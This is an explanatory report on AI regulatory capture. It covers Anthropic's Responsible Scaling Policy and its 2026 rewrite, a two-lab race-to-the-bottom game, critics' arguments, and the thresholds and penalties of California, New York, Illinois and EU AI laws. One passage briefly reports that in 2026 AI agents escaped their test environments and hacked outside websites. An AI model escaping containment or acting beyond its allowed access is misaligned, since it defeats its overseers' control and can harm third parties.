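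Existing practices are also easier to put into law. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its framework. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that in the present political climate regulators will much more readily require what AI developers already do than what none of them does. He wrote that the officials he has dealt with care "enormously" about whether a safety measure would slow the industry. If three or four companies already publish safety frameworks, a legislator can point to them when a lobbyist says a rule requiring them is unworkable.

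Dickinson's complaint about dominant companies starts from the same fact. Anthropic's defenders see a good practice becoming a general duty, while its critics see a company choosing a rule that adds no burden for it. That Anthropic adopted the practice first therefore doesn't show which side is right.

### A game between two labs

A small model shows why a careful company might want a law even if the law burdened it. Two labs each choose between being careful and cutting corners. Being careful takes time and money, so a lab that cuts corners while its competitor is careful gets ahead. The payoffs below represent commercial success in arbitrary units, with lab A's first in each cell.

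| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 1 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut corners and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what Anthropic means by a race to the bottom.

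Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any lab that cuts corners. Against a careful competitor, a lab that cuts corners now earns 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would earn by being careful. Against a competitor that also cuts corners, it earns 0 instead of 2, which is less than the 1 it would earn by being careful. Both labs therefore choose to be careful and earn 3 each. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, provided the labs expect it to be enforced. If the authorities catch only half of those who cut corners, a penalty of 2 is an expected penalty of 1, and a lab has no reason to prefer being careful.

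The same table can represent a race to the top. Suppose that when one lab is careful and the other is not, researchers and customers worth 0.6 move to the careful lab. It then earns 1.6 instead of 1, and the other earns 3.4 instead of 4. Cutting corners still earns a lab more, but only by 0.4 instead of 1, so a penalty just above 0.4 is enough to remove the advantage. If the researchers and customers who moved were worth more than 1, both labs would be careful without any law. The dispute over whether the race to the top works is largely about how much those researchers and customers are worth, which nobody has measured.

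The careful lab gains from the law in every version. If it was being careful alone, its payoff rises from 1 to 3, while its competitor's falls from 4 to 3. If both labs were cutting corners, each gains 1. In the first case, the competitor can truthfully complain that the careful lab lobbied for a law that hurt a rival and profited from it. But the careful lab only asked for a rule it was already following, so a gain from regulation does not prove capture.

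The gain does not rule out capture either. If being careful costs lab B more than lab A, perhaps because B is small, the law can raise a rival's costs, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory. Suppose B earns only 1.5 when both labs are careful, and the penalty is 3, which is enough to make B careful anyway. If both labs were cutting corners before the law, A's payoff rises from 2 to 3 and B's falls from 2 to 1.5. Whether a safety law resembles this version or the original depends on how much it costs each company to comply.

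The model also assumes that the law reaches both labs, whereas an American law may not reach a Chinese one. Its payoffs cover only the companies, so they omit the harm to the public if a careless lab causes a disaster, which is the main reason for having a safety law. Karnofsky denies that a prisoner's dilemma describes the industry today. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's slowdown as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Each lab in the table also benefits when the other is careful, so his objection is presumably that these companies do not prefer careful behaviour by everyone to a free-for-all. If he is right, the law would leave them worse off, and its supporters would have to defend it by its benefit to the public alone.

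### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's favourite example of the race to the top is its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it published in September 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, described it to governments that November as a set of if-then rules. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not release it or train more powerful ones until specified safeguards were in place. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels laboratories use for handling germs. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could give real help to someone trying to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required security strong enough to stop criminals from stealing the model, and a released version that would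 not give out information for such attacks even when experts tried to extract it.

Amodei told the summit that these policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped companies would improve on one another's versions while governments turned the best parts into "testing and auditing regimes". *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of the idea, also held that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. Moving from voluntary policies to law was thus part of the plan from the start. Sacks could call that a strategy, but Anthropic announced it openly to a room full of government representatives.

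Other companies did adopt similar documents. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version, wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies with such frameworks. Amodei overstated this in early 2025 when he told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did, according to *Don't rely on a race to the top*.

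Karnofsky says the policy also changed what Anthropic did. He believes that Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons if the company had not set a public goal. To meet that goal, Anthropic had to build filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and get many departments to accept the cost and the customer complaints. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and says that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. Karnofsky helped run this programme, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

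The last step was SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking the commitments in it. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act contain similar duties, and Anthropic describes these laws as "exactly what our RSP had set out to do".

But SB 53 requires much less than what Amodei described in 2023. Besides the framework, it mostly requires companies to report on risks and incidents. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier California bill. The RSP's central if-then promise, to stop if the safeguards were not ready, did not become law. Karnofsky says that no government has come close to requiring companies to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic also wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance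 Framework, to satisfy the law. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company can write one document for the regulator and keep another "for real".

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the public promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, instead separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and set public safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. But it now promises to strengthen future protections only if other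 companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic said its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call them safe, but passing did not prove them dangerous. Government action had been slow, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards that the highest levels seemed to require were also more than one company could put in place alone. Karnofsky added that the old promise distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. A law that let companies decide when its most burdensome requirements applied would create the same problem.

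People disagree about how firm the promise had been. The second version of the RSP allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. But Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

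Supporters of regulation see the rewrite as evidence that voluntary commitments need a law behind them. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The executive was describing the position of the lab in the table that earns 1 by being careful alone. Asked what message regulators would take from the change, Karnofsky said they might conclude that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and that this would be true. Williams and Freund thought that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for strong regulation. Anthropic has since asked for more regulation, including the mandatory testing Amodei called for in July 2026.

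Sceptics see the rewrite as evidence against the race to the top. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had ended its experiment in governing itself, and that its reasoning would make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Williams and Freund also worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. If they do, Anthropic will have led a small race to the bottom. Karnofsky replied that the promise had done little good, because he does not believe any leading company would stop for long because of such a policy. He thought abandoning it at the last moment would have sent a worse signal.

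Both readings fit the record, because the race went differently for practices that were easy to adopt and for burdensome ones. Competitors copied the framework and, in some cases, the filters, and legislators then made the framework compulsory. The promise to stop would have been very burdensome to keep, and Anthropic gave it up when it expected to be alone in keeping it. No law required the promise, although SB 53 had already passed. This supports the view that burdensome precautions need a law, but it does not show that setting an example will lead to one. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the old policy, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that the policy's theory had always depended heavily on regulation, which he now thought "extremely unlikely".

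The new policy includes a modest race-to-the-top commitment. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are clearly more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this and want other companies to promise the same. However, the cost condition limits the commitment to cheaper practices, and Anthropic remains free to change it. The company had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

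### How much credit Anthropic can claim

Even where competitors adopted the same practice, they may not have copied Anthropic. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that large labs under similar pressure from regulators may have developed similar frameworks in parallel, which makes the claim of a race to the top hard to disprove. Some evidence supports parallel development. Amodei credited the idea of such policies to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and Karnofsky says he worked on developing and pitching it with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The British government also had its own guidance on "responsible capability scaling". IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* compared Anthropic's policy with that guidance and found that the policy needed clearer thresholds.

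Anthropic can reply that it went first and that independent observers give it credit. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, and Mowshowitz, though critical of Anthropic, agrees that it got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop theirs. A clearer example is from September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access close to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. OpenAI then made the same commitment. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given the evaluators quite the access it promised, so OpenAI may have followed Anthropic in falling short as well as in making the commitment.

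The more credit Anthropic's defenders give it for the frameworks that California and New York now require, the more they support Sacks's accusation that it was "principally responsible" for state regulation. If the labs, the nonprofits and the British government were all moving the same way, that part of his accusation is weaker, and so is Anthropic's claim to have led the race. Neither side has evidence that would settle how much was due to Anthropic. That evidence would have to come from the other companies' internal records of why they wrote their frameworks and whose example they considered.

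### Whether setting the example speeds up the race

Anthropic has to be near the front to have much influence on its competitors, but a strong company at the front makes everyone else hurry. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races and drawing others into both. He adds that Anthropic could also pull others up if it were in second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks the pull would be weaker.

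Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave an example from before ChatGPT, when the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. That was a real sacrifice, but it dates from the company's early days. Mowshowitz recalls that many people understood Anthropic to have promised not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and he thinks it is plainly at the frontier now.

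Amodei believes that Anthropic's existence lowers the overall risk. Testing this would require comparing the present industry with one without Anthropic, which no one can observe. If its competitors would have moved nearly as fast anyway, Anthropic has set a good example while adding little risk, and he is probably right. If it has brought dangerous systems forward by a year or two, a few published frameworks do little to make up for that. This objection counts against building frontier models much more than against asking for laws. A legislature could require careful practices of every developer even if Anthropic were not in the lead, and any acceleration Anthropic had caused would be a further reason to do so.

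### How high the top is

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate", so a race towards it may leave every company equally unprepared. He thinks Amodei must believe that careful operation and moderate caution can make AI safe, and complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Mowshowitz is right, a law based on existing practice could do harm by making an inadequate standard look official.

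Karnofsky defends low standards as a place to start. He wants companies to adopt more and more measures that reduce risk without slowing them down, so that governments can gradually require more of these measures. He also fears that demanding too much would provoke a backlash against safety work in general. His plan is reasonable if most of the danger comes from carelessness that companies can correct without slowing down, but poor if safety requires measures that do slow them down, because competitors have not copied those measures and legislators have not required them. The two men disagree more about how dangerous the technology is than about politics, and a company cannot settle that question by setting a good example.

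## The case that AI companies mostly use their influence to weaken rules

A third group of critics, many of them academics and public-interest campaigners, doubts that governments will raise a low standard step by step, as Karnofsky hopes, because they think AI companies use their influence to keep it low. They agree with Sacks that the companies are capturing regulation, but they mean that the companies get weak rules, no rules, or rules about distant dangers that don't cover today's products.

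### What policy experts feared

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts from universities, government and civil society what capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies were trying to achieve it. They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Lobbying for a law that serves the public interest is therefore not capture.

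The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, or steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others, as a channel of influence. They named lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13 interviews, companies' influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information that officials need in 9.

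Agenda-setting is hard to see from outside because a company that does it well never has to defeat a bill. If a legislator's staff learn about AI mainly from developers, who describe the danger as the misuse of powerful future models and the remedy as testing by developers, the staff may draft a testing bill in good faith while nobody thinks to propose a law about, say, workplace surveillance.

The interviews are good evidence of what informed people outside the industry believed in 2024, but weaker evidence of what companies did. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, but not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviews also predate SB 53 and Anthropic's support for it.

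Wei and colleagues noticed that most people who discuss capture in AI mean only Stigler's version, in which established firms back strict rules to keep out newcomers. They also doubted the sincerity of some companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, citing Andreessen and LeCun among their examples. If Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to distrust its warnings, Andreessen's startup investments and LeCun's job at Meta at the time are reasons to distrust their accusations.

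### Counting capture in the news

In a larger study of press coverage, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of capture, including lobbying, meeting privately with officials, funding research, and officials owning shares in companies that the government regulates. Two researchers then separately read the same 100 news articles, marked the patterns they found and settled their differences by discussion.

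The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events: the 2023 British AI summit, the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 South Korean summit and the 2025 French summit. They found 249 instances of the patterns across the 100 articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

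According to the summary that Birhane and colleagues published with the paper, the most common patterns concerned public debate and the evasion of existing law. In public debate, companies or sympathetic officials portrayed regulation as unnecessary or obsolete. To evade existing law, companies ignored antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws or stretched their meaning. The researchers also found 11 recurring arguments used to justify this conduct. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness.

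None of the 11 arguments is a warning that AI is dangerous. Most are for fewer, later or voluntary rules. This is some evidence that fear is not the industry's main tool for shaping the law, and it supports critics who think the industry as a whole pushes for weaker rules.

It offers little evidence about Anthropic, however. The researchers' term "Big AI" covers Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. They selected the Reuters stories by searching titles for the names of several companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. The pattern closest to what Sacks alleges is "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful about it. No pattern describes a company that seeks strict rules to burden its rivals, so the coders were unlikely to record such a case.

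The patterns counted in the figure of 249 are means of influence, and the researchers marked them whether or not any rule changed as a result. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, a private meeting that leaves policy unchanged is not capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs and that their results do not show how the patterns affect regulation.

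News coverage is a poor sample of what companies do. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only about 3% of the Reuters stories. The gap presumably reflects who chose the articles and why. A news agency readily reports a lawsuit or a fine but seldom hears about a conversation in a minister's office, so a count of its stories probably exaggerates lawbreaking relative to lobbying. The coding also involved much judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had marked exactly the same patterns in 21 articles and no pattern in common in 35, so another team might have reached a quite different total.

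### How asking for rules could weaken them

Critics say that even the few AI companies that ask for regulation want weak rules, because they expect some regulation anyway and back mild measures to head off bolder reform. In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, Sarah Myers West, one of the institute's researchers, pointed to the "very, very delicate phrasing" of OpenAI's requests. She said OpenAI asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above a certain threshold, which left out everything it was already selling.

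Sacks also attacks thresholds, but he says they are so low that they cover small companies, while West says they are too high, or too far in the future, to cover anyone's current products. Her criticism fits a request for rules on hypothetical future models better than SB 53, which binds large developers already in business.

Safety techniques may also weaken the law by replacing it. Yew and Judge (2025) showed that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). A company might, for instance, present a test or a filter as the solution to a danger, and officials might then accept it in place of a duty that a court could enforce. SB 53 falls between a voluntary standard and a firm legal duty, because the state can enforce a company's safety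 framework but the company can avoid breaching it by promising little.

Other critics say that public alarm leads to too little action. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticizing AI hype, called the companies' talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm the public before they sell shares on the stock market. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reported his remark in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic had proposed a global system for pausing development of the most advanced AI. The proposal applied only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, and few people expected that condition to be met soon. A company loses nothing by offering to stop on terms that nobody will accept. But a careful lab that feared being overtaken would set the same condition, so the proposal does not show whether Anthropic was sincere.

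Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a safety advocacy organisation, fears the same catastrophes the companies describe. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). So people who take the danger seriously can also accuse the companies of weakening rules.

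Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to the September essay in which Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since it has not led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He calls the essay "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He expects Anthropic to revise any proposal that gets in its way, and wants government to enforce the rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who argued that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

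Noah (2026) reached a similar position the day before in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was already doubtful in September, when Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators. It became harder to defend in November, when he suggested that Congress also require risk assessments and independent audits, and let the government block the training or release of a model. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. A company that wanted weak rules would be unlikely to ask for the government to have that power. Karpf could still reply that Anthropic would be choosing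 the rules, and that asking for them risks little while the government opposes them.

By the end of November, eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law. The critics had predicted this, but it does not confirm their explanation. Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, and his opposition would have been enough to stop even a bill that Anthropic sincerely wanted.

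A better test is whether a company keeps its own promises when the threat of regulation fades. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* recalls that before the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, a few European oil companies announced plans to cut production, apparently because they feared governments might force them to. Governments never did, and the companies abandoned most of the plans while continuing to lobby against laws they disliked. Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy in February 2026 looks similar, except that the company then asked for stricter laws than before.

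### Whether talk of extinction displaces present harms

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, was drawing attention away from dangers that already exist. She gave the example of military AI, saying "these systems are already used to kill people". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, similarly argues that "the real danger is not in the future".

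Critics argue that legislators have limited time and hold hearings on whichever danger fills the news. Extinction is a convenient subject for companies because no victim can sue over it yet and rules against it need not affect their current contracts. The Associated Press listed subjects that talk of extinction pushes out of view, including mass surveillance, AI systems that hack without control and the environmental effects of data centres. Wei's interviewees raised a more general version of this worry, that rules would emphasise some goals too heavily.

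One piece of evidence is the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Industry took part in writing it, and successive drafts weakened it until protections for human rights became optional, according to an analysis that Birhane and colleagues cite. Anthropic praises the same code for requiring safety frameworks like its own. As Shoker's argument would predict, duties about catastrophe survived while duties about rights became optional. But companies may have lobbied against the rights provisions simply because they were costly, in which case they would have done so even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

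Some evidence goes against this case. Clark's speech of October 2025 raised employment and mental health as well as misaligned systems. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. Coxon's warning about humanity's survival led to a demand for more regulation of the whole industry. The warning may have been harder for the companies to steer because it came from a departing employee.

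Some dangers once considered distant are now present. In 2026, AI agents from leading companies escaped their test environments and hacked outside websites. Shoker's side can call this a present harm that the companies would rather not discuss, and Anthropic can call it an early case of the loss of control it has warned about. A law requiring companies to report such incidents would address both concerns. The choice between focusing on distant and present dangers matters most when they need different remedies. Testing for biological weapons, for example, will not prevent surveillance or the use of copyrighted work.

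Neither Shoker nor Whittaker measures the displacement. A researcher could count the hearings and bills that dealt with each kind of harm before and after the companies' most prominent warnings, and compare the counts with those from a field where no such warnings occurred. Without a comparison like this, the charge is plausible but unproven.

### Who knows enough to write the rules

The companies usually answer these critics by saying that regulators need their technical knowledge. Birhane and colleagues found the argument in the press that lawmakers misunderstand the technology and that companies "are better placed to uncover problems". This argument has considerable merit. A developer can study a model for months before anyone outside sees it, and Anthropic's monitoring of how people use Claude revealed that attackers were using it for espionage. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry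 participation is "both inevitable and desirable", especially when it gives regulators technical expertise.

The critics answer that knowing about a system does not entitle its owner to decide which rules apply to it. The New Republic wrote that Amodei acts as though he had special knowledge of how to regulate his company but wants what every chief executive wants, "to write his own rules". The companies' knowledge also has limits, as Anthropic's inconclusive danger tests showed, but an outsider with less access would have found the models at least as hard to judge.

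Persuasion's *We Need an AI Regulator* calls the American government's own capacity "woefully deficient" and warns that the government's usual solution, hiring private actors to do the work, could easily lead to capture by the largest companies. Waiting until officials have learned enough is also risky, because the industry grows richer and politically stronger in the meantime. Wei and colleagues therefore want to build expertise that does not depend on the companies, through technical staff in government, independent funding for academics and publicly owned computing infrastructure.

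The United States already has a small office of this kind, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests some companies' models. Conrad Stosz, who used to run it, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from CAISI. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he might well gain from the arrangement he criticizes, which makes his criticism more credible. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

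Tran and colleagues tested part of the argument about expertise by examining companies' written comments to regulators. American agencies usually invite public comment when they consider a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal rules and requests for information about AI, and used an AI model to identify the sources each comment cited. They then compared businesses with other commenters, controlling for comment length.

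In their comments, government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. When businesses cited their own organisation's research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review. One theory of capture holds that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, but Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators this way. They add that businesses' thin evidence "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

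Their findings therefore weaken the claim that companies overwhelm officials with research, at least in their comments, and the claim that companies supply much of the knowledge that is supposed to justify their role in policymaking. The study is a limited test of the AI labs because its business category includes any firm that commented. Companies may also contribute real expertise without citing anything, and they can inform or influence officials through private meetings and testimony to Congress, which leave no citations to count. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. The researchers suggest that firms may leave the formal argument to their associations.

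### Where these critics agree with Sacks and where they contradict him

Both camps distrust the companies' stated motives and sometimes make the same accusation. In September 2026 Sacks told the leading companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". In October Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the same request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Sacks also said that METR, the testing organisation Amodei had named as a possible embedded evaluator, was not independent, and Karpf quotes a writer who says the same.

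These critics disagree about the remedy. Sacks wants the government to do less. Ya Libnan quotes him objecting that audits and other fixed costs would crush the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building. Karpf and Noah want the government to do more and the companies to have less say in it. Birhane and colleagues recommend independent audits and binding rules for contacts between officials and industry, modeled on proposals for the tobacco industry. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) go furthest in *AI Policy for Whom?*, arguing that even the EU's AI Act puts economic growth above justice and collective welfare. They propose an openly anti-capitalist policy with democratic control over the technology. They see capture as a feature of the economic system, so they think replacing one company's lobbyists would change little.

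By this camp's standards, Sacks is part of the problem. His warnings that regulation damages startups and handicaps America against China closely resemble the most common arguments in Birhane's sample. He also fitted two of the study's patterns while he was the White House adviser, because he repeated the industry's position and held stakes in the industry. He could still be right about Anthropic, and Anthropic could still be right about the danger despite its own interests.

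Product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes, is a remedy that appeals to people on both sides. The Townhall column, which supports Sacks, criticizes Amodei's September essay for omitting it and argues that liability, unlike the fixed cost of an audit, "scales with what a product does". Karpf cited Khan in support of liability. It would apply to products already on sale, which meets the objection about present harms, and it would need no licensing agency for a company to capture. But courts normally act after the damage, and although a lawsuit can compensate someone whose data a company misused, no company could pay for the kind of catastrophe that Amodei and Kokotajlo fear.

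## Which companies the AI safety laws bind and what compliance costs

Sacks says state AI rules damage startups. The academics and campaigners on the other side say AI companies keep the rules too weak to matter. Anyone can check both claims against the text of the laws.

Three American states have laws on the most capable AI models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share whole paragraphs and the same two thresholds. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous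 calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner.

The table compares these laws with SB 1047, a stricter California bill that failed, and with the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million, or a large adaptation of such a model costing over $10 million | Safety protocol, means of shutting the model down, reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or similar harm, yearly outside audit, incident reports in 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for a repeat, where the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
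| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments. All frontier developers: basic report on each model, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53 without the whistleblower rules, plus incident reports in 72 hours. Large developers also register and pay a fee | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
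| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus incident reports in 72 hours. Large developers also register, pay a fee and hire an independent auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any provider on the EU market; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue exemption | All: technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data. Above 10²⁵: test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

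### How the state laws became lighter

Negotiations weakened both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let companies send the state a confidential summary of the risks of models they use internally, where an earlier version had required publication. The final law also omits the outside audits that another draft would have required from 2030. According to a second Assembly analysis, that date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

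New York also moved closer to California's law. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended version cut these to $1 million and $3 million and replaced a definition based on computing power with California's revenue threshold.

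These changes made the laws cheaper for both small and large companies, so they fit the complaint about weak rules better than the complaint about harm to rivals. Illinois has since moved in the other direction, generally choosing the stricter version wherever California and New York differed, according to DLA Piper (2026). It is also the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

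Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was the opposite of Sacks's. He vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the law could give the public false comfort. Every exemption for small companies carries this risk, which people arguing about capture tend to leave out.

The penalties in the state laws are tiny for the leading companies. With revenue running at $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company with revenue of $501 million needs about 17 hours. Each violation counts separately, and bad publicity may do more harm than the fine, but the sum itself would matter little to either company. SB 1047's penalty would have grown with the cost of training the model, reaching $100 million for a first offence involving a model that cost $1 billion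 to train. The EU's ceiling grows with revenue and would be nearly $2 billion for Anthropic. That ceiling never falls below €15 million, which is harsh on startups. A company with €10 million in revenue could in theory be fined the full €15 million, although the Act also requires fines to be proportionate.

### What SB 53 asks of companies under $500 million

Amodei's main defence in October 2025 was that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That is nearly right, but according to an analysis by the California Legislature, the final bill still subjects frontier developers below that line "to a less stringent transparency report". The next table shows which duties apply to a company that has trained a model above the computing threshold.

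| Duty under SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue of $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Allow staff who work on these risks to report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No |
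| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Yes | No |
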